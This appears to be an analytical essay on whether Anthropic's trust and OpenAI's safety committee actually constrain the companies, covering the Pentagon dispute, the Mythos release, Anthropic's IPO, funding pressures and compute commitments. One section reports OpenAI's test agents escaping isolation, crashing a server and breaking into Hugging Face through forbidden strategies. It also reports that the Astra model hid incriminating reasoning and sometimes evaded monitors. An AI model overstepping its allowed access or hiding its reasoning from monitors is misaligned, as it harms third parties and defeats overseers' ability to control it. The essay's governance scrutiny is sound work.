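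On February 24, 2026, three days before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this unconditional promise. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a plan for improving the company's safeguards. Under the new policy, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

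Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors rushed ahead. This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic paused for a year and less careful companies didn't, the world might end up with equally powerful models and weaker safeguards, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation.

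Critics answered that everyone knew about competitors in 2023. The promise was valuable because it would apply when a pause was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as such a pause was becoming more likely. The company had also raised $30 billion that month. This does not show that investors asked for the change, but it is harder to raise money for a company that might have to stop training its next model.

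Anthropic has kept the same position since. Mowshowitz reads its October filing to mean that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but still will not slow down alone.

Nobody forced Anthropic to revise the policy, and the revision removed a possible cost. An ordinary company would have been at least as eager to make it. The earlier version required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. If they objected, they didn't prevent the change. They may have found Kaplan's argument convincing, which would be a reasonable judgment rather than timidity.

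Still, the revision should lower confidence that the mission binds. Suppose the revision was 35% likely if the mission binds, because the argument about competitors is good, and 60% likely if it doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the mission binds should then be 37% confident. The argument about competitors also has no obvious limit, because a lab in a close race can nearly always say that a sacrifice would only help someone worse.

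### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organizations so that they could repair important systems before attackers had anything similar. The group included the US government, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). About nine weeks later, in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with additional safeguards.

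Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, so this is the best candidate for a case where the trust helped change what Anthropic did with a model. The trust would have been a cause if the trustees talked reluctant executives out of a general release, but not if they only expressed approval after executives had already decided to limit access.

Holding Mythos back probably cost Anthropic some revenue. Judging by its third-quarter figures, its revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If a general release in April would have raised revenue by 10% during the nine-week delay, Anthropic lost around $800 million. The figure could be much lower, especially if Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to sell such a large model widely. Some critics suspected such a shortage, and others thought the company was using the model's danger as advertising.

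Anthropic's explanation seems more convincing than either suspicion, because a tool that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands. But that danger would have worried an ordinary company too. A lab whose model helped criminals break into hospitals would face lawsuits, angry customers and probably new laws. OpenAI later took a similar approach with its Astra model, at first limiting its advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Both companies have mission bodies, so the similarity doesn't show what a lab without one would do, but it does make the decision look less like one that only Anthropic's trust would produce.

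The case is therefore modest evidence for the trust. If a report of trustees urging caution was 40% likely when the mission constrains the company and 30% likely when it doesn't, the probability that it does rises from 50% to 57%. Minutes showing that executives proposed a general release and the trustees objected would justify a much larger increase.

### What OpenAI did before and after the attack on Hugging Face

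Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times reported this at the end of September, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's summary.

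Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline of other chances to stop:

- On May 12, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed in May but did not understand its significance.
- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
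- Later in July, agents broke into Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

The group concluded that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Either nobody told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems, which made its legal power to halt a release useless during those two months, or somebody did and the committee allowed the testing to continue. Either possibility weakens the claim that the mission is binding, though the main remedy would be better reporting in the first case and different committee members in the second.

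OpenAI gave the committee a role in its response beyond overseeing the investigation. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that it was tightening controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefing the committee on the effects of those controls. OpenAI did not say in the statement that the committee had ordered any of them, and the briefings alone do not show that it did.

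Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company then paused part of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Experts told Forlini that the computing costs of investigating the attack were probably between $4 million and $15 million. The new controls were more expensive. OpenAI estimates that they add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, which would be $200 million if those parts otherwise cost $1 billion.

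OpenAI said that the new controls were not a direct response to the Hugging Face attack. It had also found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, at which its Preparedness Framework required a pause in development. A pause required by a written rule is somewhat better evidence of a commitment to safety than one left to an executive's discretion. But the framework is OpenAI's own policy, and the company was already rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

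On September 3, 44 days after admitting that its models were behind the attack, OpenAI released Astra, which it had tested extensively. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier model, because it had more control over its visible reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

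That was a real conflict between caution and speed, and the committee had the final say. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the second week of September, according to a version of a TechCrunch report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. OpenAI's long explanation of why Astra was ready does not mention the committee. The committee presumably let the release go ahead, perhaps after asking hard questions, but outsiders cannot know what it asked for.

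In a September 9 letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman the right questions: when the committee learned about the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Blumenthal also cited reporting that OpenAI had set the terms of an outside audit and given the auditors only one week of data. If the committee was overseeing the investigation, it either accepted the one-week limit or did not know about it.

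Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is more impressive than the July pause, since OpenAI held back a finished product just after a month of new scrutiny. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Christiano had joined the committee two weeks earlier, but that timing alone is weak evidence that the committee was responsible.

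OpenAI and its critics draw opposite lessons from these events. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. OpenAI says it learned from a new kind of failure. It first treated the attack as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

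The response cost OpenAI money, but the company had less choice than Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, senators were asking questions, and California would eventually sue. Almost any company whose software had broken into another business would have paused and tightened its controls, so the events since July are about as likely whether or not OpenAI's mission constrains its decisions. The decisions of May and June reflect worse on OpenAI, because executives kept to the schedule despite the warnings when nobody outside was watching.

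Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, though OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. What Anthropic's trustees knew about the company's testing, and when, matters for the same reasons as what Kolter's committee knew.

### The five cases scored

| Case | Cost real money? | Free to choose otherwise? | Mission body caused it or made it possible? | Ordinary company would have differed? |
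|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board fires Altman, November 2023 | Put the share sale and the company's staff at risk, but apparently not for safety | Yes | Yes, but the board had to reverse the decision in four days | Unclear |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Yes, a contract worth up to $200 million and an unknown amount of other business | Yes | No public evidence | Probably |
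| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | No, it removed a possible cost | Yes | The trust had a right to consultation and did not prevent it | No |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, April to June 2026 | Probably, but the amount is unknown | Yes | Possibly, since trustees reportedly encouraged it | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face attack, July and August 2026 | Yes, through lost time and more expensive training | Only partly | The committee oversaw the review, but there is no known order from it | Probably not |

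The mission body clearly caused one of the five decisions, the firing of Altman, and pressure from employees and Microsoft reversed it within days. Anthropic's trustees may have partly caused the limited release of Mythos. In the other three cases, the public evidence suggests that executives were the cause. None of the five cases meets all four criteria. The two delays that Kolter described under oath might meet all four, because the committee itself asked for them, but too little information about them is public to score them.

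## What changes once shares trade publicly

Public investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they set the price of its shares every trading day. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and it can also sell new shares to raise money or use them to buy other companies. A low share price makes all three harder, so investors can influence safety decisions without winning a vote.

Private companies face some of this pressure too. The employees who revolted at OpenAI in 2023 were waiting to sell shares in a company that had never listed. But a private company's valuation changes every few months, when it raises money, while a listed company's changes every few seconds.

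### How a share price affects decisions

Public trading probably affects a lab most strongly through employees' pay. An engineer who is due to receive 10,000 Anthropic shares over the next two years would have $1.21 million in stock at $121 a share, roughly the price on December 3, 2026, but $830,000 at the offering price of $83. A candidate choosing between Anthropic and Google makes the same calculation and also considers where the price is heading.

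A lower share price makes raising capital only slightly more dilutive for existing owners, at least while a company is doing well. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares. To raise $50 billion, it would have to sell about 413 million new shares at $121 each, or about 602 million at $83. A fall of almost a third in the share price would therefore reduce the existing owners' stake by about one more percentage point. Acquisitions paid for in shares work the same way. A $10 billion acquisition would take 83 million shares at the higher price and 120 million at the lower one.

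Public companies are also compared with their rivals every quarter, and Anthropic experienced this even before it listed. Its revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, but Mowshowitz reported that its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. He attributed this to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

The full accounts followed on November 2. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue was $17.0 billion, slightly above the earlier figure, and that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have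 reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's charitable program turned a profit into a loss in the last quarter investors saw before the offering, and they still bought $93.5 billion of shares. Investors can evidently accept a cost that the company explains. A safety delay is harder to accept because the accounts don't list it separately. It appears as slower growth, which looks the same as losing customers to a competitor.

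The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

### One delay, followed through

Suppose Anthropic postpones a new model by three months because testers cannot rule out that it would help criminals attack hospitals. The model would have brought in $1 billion a month, and no customers wait for it, so the company loses $3 billion in sales.

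The lost sales equal only about 0.14% of Anthropic's $2.2 trillion market value. But investors don't know whether the testers found a real danger or the model is just disappointing, and meanwhile a rival releases a strong one. The shares fall 20%, from $121 to about $97, and Anthropic's owners lose $440 billion on paper, nearly 150 times the lost sales.

The engineer's 10,000 shares are now worth $968,000. A rival's offer of $1.2 million in stock over the same two years was not worth moving for before the share price fell, but it is now worth $232,000 more than those shares. If annual departures rise from 10% to 15%, a team of 200 loses 30 people a year instead of 20. Anthropic could keep more of them by topping up their grants, but making up for the fall would take 25% more shares per person.

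Six months later, the testers of the next model ask for two extra months. The executives remember what happened last time and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though no investor has voted or made a threat. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust receive the test results and a recommendation to release the model, and may never learn that anyone asked for a delay.

Each of these steps might not follow from the one before. If the price fall, the damaging departures and the looser decision each had a 50% chance of following from the previous step, one delay in eight would lead to all three. Some staff joined Anthropic because of its safety mission and would be more likely to leave if it rushed. A reckless release could also hurt the share price far more than a delay. If OpenAI had been listed in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, its shares might have fallen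 further than they would have after a delay.

The one-in-eight figure may still understate the share price's influence, because executives can predict that the price will fall and avoid the first delay. Directors could weaken that influence with little effort by asking to see all of the testers' requests for delays, including those that executives refused.

### Evidence from companies that listed

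Companies tend to list when they are doing unusually well, so comparing them before and after listing is misleading. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) instead studies American companies that filed to list between 1985 and 2003, comparing those that listed with those that withdrew. Whether a company listed depended partly on how the Nasdaq index moved in the two months after it filed. Those movements had little to do with the quality of the company's research, so which companies listed was partly determined by chance.

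The companies that listed produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but later inventors cited those patents about 40% less. Many skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive, although the companies hired new people and bought more technology from outside. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers with secure jobs feel less pressure.

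The 40% figure does not apply to Anthropic, because Bernstein's companies were far smaller and patent citations measure the originality of research rather than its safety. The finding about departures probably does apply, since people who can sell their shares can afford to quit. A rising share price could therefore shrink a safety team, just as a falling one could. The finding about secure chief executives is mildly encouraging for Anthropic, whose founders are unusually hard to remove.

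*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compares listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. Listed companies also raised investment less when their opportunities improved, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. The paper concludes that managers of listed companies were probably sacrificing long-term projects to please investors.

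However, Naomi Feldman and colleagues used corporate tax returns in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021) and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development. Neither result helps much in predicting Anthropic's total spending, since investors currently reward AI companies for enormous investments. For safety, the question is what Anthropic spends the money on. If short-term pressure does lead it to cut anything, it will most likely cut projects that won't bring in revenue soon, such as research on how to tell whether a model is hiding its goals.

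Founders with extra votes might be able to protect such projects, and investors do not seem to demand much in return. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the better returns, because founders with a very promising company are in the best position to demand extra votes. Ritter's figures also don't show whether the founders used their control to protect anything other than profit.

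The listed PBCs, which should be the closest comparison, have hardly been tested. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, asked its shareholders in early 2021 to approve its conversion to a PBC, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favor. By the end of 2022, Veeva's shares had fallen from roughly $280 at the conversion to about $160, Warby Parker's from about $54 on its first day of trading in 2021 to about $13, and Lemonade's from an offering price of $29 in 2020 to about $14. Most technology shares did badly in 2022, so PBC status probably did not cause these declines.

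None of the three has faced a well-known choice between its public benefit and a large part of its revenue. They make their money by pursuing their missions, such as selling affordable glasses or reliable software. Veeva's vote shows that shareholders will accept PBC status when they expect it to cost them nothing, but Anthropic's mission could cost its shareholders a great deal.

### The case that a listing helps

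Stavros Gadinis is more hopeful and thinks mandatory disclosure and investors' questions may make safety conduct easier to check. A private company decides what to publish about an accident or a delay, whereas a listed one has to update its statement of risks and face analysts' questions.

According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended filing, for example, added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring extra safety requirements. The first version of the filing, from a week earlier, did not contain this warning. Anthropic might have published the warning anyway, but it had to update the filing before it could sell shares.

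Regular accounts also help outsiders estimate what a safety decision costs. If Anthropic had been listed in April 2026, when it limited access to its Mythos model, analysts on the next earnings call would have asked about the lost sales. The $800 million estimate would then be based on more than guesswork.

Disclosure rules leave a large gap, however, because they cover what matters to investors, and a dangerous event can be financially trivial. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A listed OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But it could have decided that most of the 80 or more other occasions when it lost control of its agents were immaterial, even though they were the best warning of what was coming.

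The rules also don't require a company to publish what its trustees or safety committee said about a release. A listing should therefore make it easier to see whether a company gave up money, but it will help much less in identifying who made it do so.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic discussed risk at length in its IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's listing. The section fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

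Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

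Anthropic told investors on the cover of its filing that its directors have a duty to balance profit with other interests. The filing also describes a principle that has already cost money. Nolan quoted a warning that the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

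Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up to avoid it. He wrote that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also described most of the document as repetitive boilerplate.

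Anthropic's defenders can point to the sentences that Nolan quoted, which no normal business would write. Lawyers also draft risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so the flat tone is standard. But Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on what matters most to shareholders, which is how chief executive Dario Amodei and the board intend to make decisions in which caution costs billions of dollars. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, so he should expect to face such decisions. Investors can infer from a duty to balance interests only that these decisions are possible.

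In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The threshold in its safety policy covers the same kind of progress. The company has in effect told investors that its future depends on something its own rules treat as a reason for extra care. If those rules ever require it to slow down, shareholders will compare the slowdown with the plan they bought into.

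The long list of risks also mostly concerns investors, so Chakravorti wants a second prospectus for everyone else. This limits Gadinis's argument, because securities law was never meant to inform the general public.

### The founders' pledges

A one-dollar move in the share price changes each founder's wealth by about $240 million. At $121 a share, each founder's stake is worth $29 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce each stake to $5.8 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost each founder $580 million instead of $2.9 billion.

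The pledge probably weakens personal greed more than you would guess from these numbers, because someone with $5.8 billion can buy more or less the same things as someone with $5.2 billion. The founders also made the promise publicly, so breaking it would embarrass them.

Giving away money does less to address other motives. A founder who plans to spend $23 billion on curing diseases has an admirable reason to want the shares to rise, just as the OpenAI Foundation does. Founders may also want to beat OpenAI or keep enough influence to shape how the world handles AI, and donating their wealth doesn't satisfy either wish. Weiss (2026) made a similar objection to caps on investors' profits, arguing in the Arizona State Law Journal that they often fail when the owners have strategic goals or can benefit indirectly.

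Employees have made no such pledge as a group. In the example above, delaying the model put pressure on the company through employees' pay, so even seven founders with no interest in money would have to worry about engineers leaving.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to charities or direct payments to groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price and about $102 billion on December 3.

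The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were the $1.5 trillion value at the offering, the first addition would become possible at $2.25 trillion and would be worth about $45 billion. The fund therefore shares the company's success but gives nobody a reason to accept less of it. A board keen to help displaced workers would have one more reason to want the company to grow.

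The fund also has little or no independence. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company, rather than a charity, to be free to choose between different kinds of giving. A charity would have had its own legal duties and oversight by an attorney general. Anthropic did rule out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, in the United States or abroad.

If AI puts millions of people out of work, the fund's $100 billion could do a lot of good. But the fund's shares carry almost no votes, and it has no role in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

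### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares have moved so much since November 19 that it is hard to connect the price with anything the company did.

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offering | $83 |
| November 19, close | Just over $97 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 |
| Lowest point that week | $73.85 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 |
| December 3 | About $121 |

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later, the shares fell below the $83 offering price. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the fall "the real price discovery", though three brokerages stayed positive. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the closing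 price that day.

The recovery was even faster, adding about $850 billion to Anthropic's value in less than two weeks between the low and December 3. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported a 15.9% rise on November 30 alone. By December 3 the shares had gained 46% in five days, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion.

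*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, who may have added to the swings. Swings this large also weaken the first link in the example of the delayed model. If the share price can move 15% in a day when no model has been delayed, executives can tell themselves and their staff that a fall will pass. But employees who have just watched their savings fall by a quarter may be less willing to accept another loss.

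The main development in conduct so far is the plan for federal oversight of advanced AI that Amodei published on November 30. It includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits by the government or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast the technology may develop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reported the plan while that day's trading was still under way. Calling for limits on his own industry on the seventh day of trading suggests that Amodei was not worried only about the share price.

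The rise in the shares that day does not prove that investors liked the plan. Technology shares had been recovering, and investors may have thought that Congress would ignore the plan, or that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. The proposal was also less of a competitive risk for Anthropic because it would bind every company at once, and Anthropic has said that it will not slow down alone. There is no public sign yet that the share price has made Anthropic hurry or delay a model, but two weeks is too soon to expect one.

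### Why OpenAI is waiting

OpenAI says it is waiting to list because some of its plans are easier to carry out as a private company and because it has safety work to do first. Both reasons imply that public shareholders would get in the way of something, but OpenAI has not said what. It may expect investors to punish pauses like the one it imposed on its training in July and August, in which case waiting protects safety only until trading begins. It may also prefer to keep its spending, its losses or its record of escaped agents out of a public filing, which would benefit OpenAI but make it harder for others to check on it.

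While OpenAI stays private, it has no daily share price, but it faces the same underlying pressure. It still pays its staff in stock, competes with Anthropic for the same researchers and has to persuade investors to fund it, which was difficult in the autumn. OpenAI's employees can now also compare the price of their shares with Anthropic's public share price. If safety work was the main reason for the delay, OpenAI should be able to tell investors in 2027 what it finished in the meantime.

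## What a shortage of funding would do

An investor without votes can still change how a company is governed if the company badly needs the money. The investor can make payment conditional on a new legal structure, a revenue target or a deadline, and the directors then approve the change themselves because they fear running out of cash. Controlling the board offers little protection against this unless the company can afford to refuse the money.

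### The money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI had changed its structure for investors once before. It went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, according to Contrary Research. In 2024, new investors wanted the cap removed.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed a for-profit conversion within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round and planned to supply $30 billion of it, but could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025.

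At least $16.6 billion therefore depended on the restructuring. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts obtained by the writer Ed Zitron and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Without the $16.6 billion, OpenAI would have had to find other investors quickly or spend much less.

OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024, less than three months after it accepted the two-year deadline. The for-profit company would have run the whole business. The nonprofit would have received shares in that company and hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The shares would have made the nonprofit very rich, but it would have lost the power to choose the company's directors.

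The people who changed this plan did not need OpenAI's money. Former employees, Nobel laureates and legal scholars signed Not For Private Gain's open letter in April 2025, and a coalition of California charities petitioned the state's attorney general. Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware could make these complaints a serious threat, because they could sue to stop a nonprofit from giving up control of its assets. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring closed nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline, with the foundation still appointing the board.

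SoftBank paid in full anyway, completing its investment in December 2025. Investors got the ordinary shares with unlimited returns that they had wanted. The first plan would have given away more control than these investors turned out to require. A more cynical explanation is that they accepted the foundation's control because they did not expect it to be used against them. That is hard to dismiss because the two boards overlap.

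The foundation's directors had supported the first plan. They were prepared to give up the foundation's main power to secure funding, but two state officials prevented it.

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It promised $15 billion at the start and made the other $35 billion depend on conditions, which reportedly included a listing or the achievement of AGI. If that money still depends on a listing, postponing the listing for safety work would also delay the money.

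### Why Anthropic went to the Gulf

In 2025 Anthropic loosened one of its limits on investors in order to raise money. The year before, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling a stake in Anthropic, the company had refused to let Saudi Arabia buy it, reportedly for national security reasons. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

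Amodei's main reason was money. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without access to that money. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

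He was willing for Anthropic to accept purely financial investment, but he still thought it dangerous to build the largest data centers in the Gulf, where authoritarian governments could gain control of them. He also saw that an investor without votes might gain influence, because Anthropic would find it harder to refuse the investor's other requests if it hoped for more money in later rounds. He proposed raising as much as possible without agreeing to such requests, and refusing them if they came.

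Anthropic then took money from Gulf state funds. The research firm Sacra lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was one of several co-leaders of its $30 billion round in February 2026. OpenAI, which had fewer reservations, took money from MGX in October 2024 and announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi the following May.

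There is no public evidence that Gulf investors asked Anthropic to change a policy, or that the trustees had any say in whether to accept the investors' money. Critics worry about the argument that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier, which its leaders used again when they dropped the promise to pause. A company that was actually running out of money would find that argument even more persuasive.

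### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Sacra. Zinner reported from the final prospectus that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale after fees. Together, these amounts come to about $249 billion. Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion from its banks, but the calculation below leaves this out because lenders may restrict credit in a crisis.

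Anthropic's commitments come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion, and its adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. The adjusted margin leaves out employees' pay in shares and non-cash donations. On that basis, Anthropic was spending about $57.7 billion a year, with $39.5 billion going to computing and infrastructure and $18.2 billion to everything else.

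Suppose these other costs stay at $18.2 billion a year and Anthropic buys no computing power beyond what it has already agreed to buy. The payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 would come to about $117 billion a year if spread evenly.

| | Revenue stalls | Revenue falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $67.8 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | $21 billion | $41 billion |
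| Money left at that point | $228 billion | $207 billion |
| Shortfall per year from then until the end of 2030 | $68 billion | $88 billion |
| Position at the end of 2030 | $8 billion left | $78 billion short |

If revenue stalled, Anthropic's money would just about last until 2031. If revenue fell by 30%, the money would run out around February 2030. Taxes, interest income and the timing of payments would change these dates, and a collapse in the share price could force Anthropic to pay its staff more in cash.

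The stalled case is already somewhat pessimistic, since Sacra estimated that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. Anthropic would need revenue of about $135 billion a year, twice its third-quarter rate, to cover its costs from late 2027 to 2030. That seems plausible, given that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year earlier.

But a fall of 30% is possible too. Herrera and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than a fifth of what Anthropic owed over the following year.

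Amodei says Anthropic prepares for this. At a conference in December 2025, he said that the company has to order computing power years before it knows what demand will be, and that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he expects it to beat about nine times out of ten. He said this before Anthropic made many of its current commitments, and the company still says in its prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet them.

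Pressure from investors would also begin long before the money ran out. In the 30% case, Anthropic would have about $120 billion left in September 2028, enough for another 16 months, and potential investors could calculate this too. By then it would have gone two years without ordering more computing power, which it would probably see as falling behind. It would therefore be asking for money while it still had plenty, and investors might already be able to set conditions.

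### What Anthropic could cancel

Anthropic has to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, even if it uses less computing power than it ordered. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found these terms in the October filing. Google's minimum is about $121 billion, after an increase in a later filing. Together, the three minimums make up about 31% of everything Anthropic has committed to spend. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop parts of the Microsoft contract if the capacity never arrives.

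Of its computing contracts, Anthropic could most easily leave the one with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) expects Anthropic to drop this supplier first because the computing power is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

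Canceling the SpaceXAI contract would save less in the first year than it seems to. Of an earlier total of $69.8 billion in payments due by September 2027, Cape Fear Advisors counts about $45.8 billion for longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion as conditional. That leaves about $19.7 billion for short-term computing, roughly what SpaceXAI would charge until Anthropic could leave. The later total of $70.7 billion therefore seems to include only the months Anthropic cannot avoid, and keeping SpaceXAI for longer would add to it.

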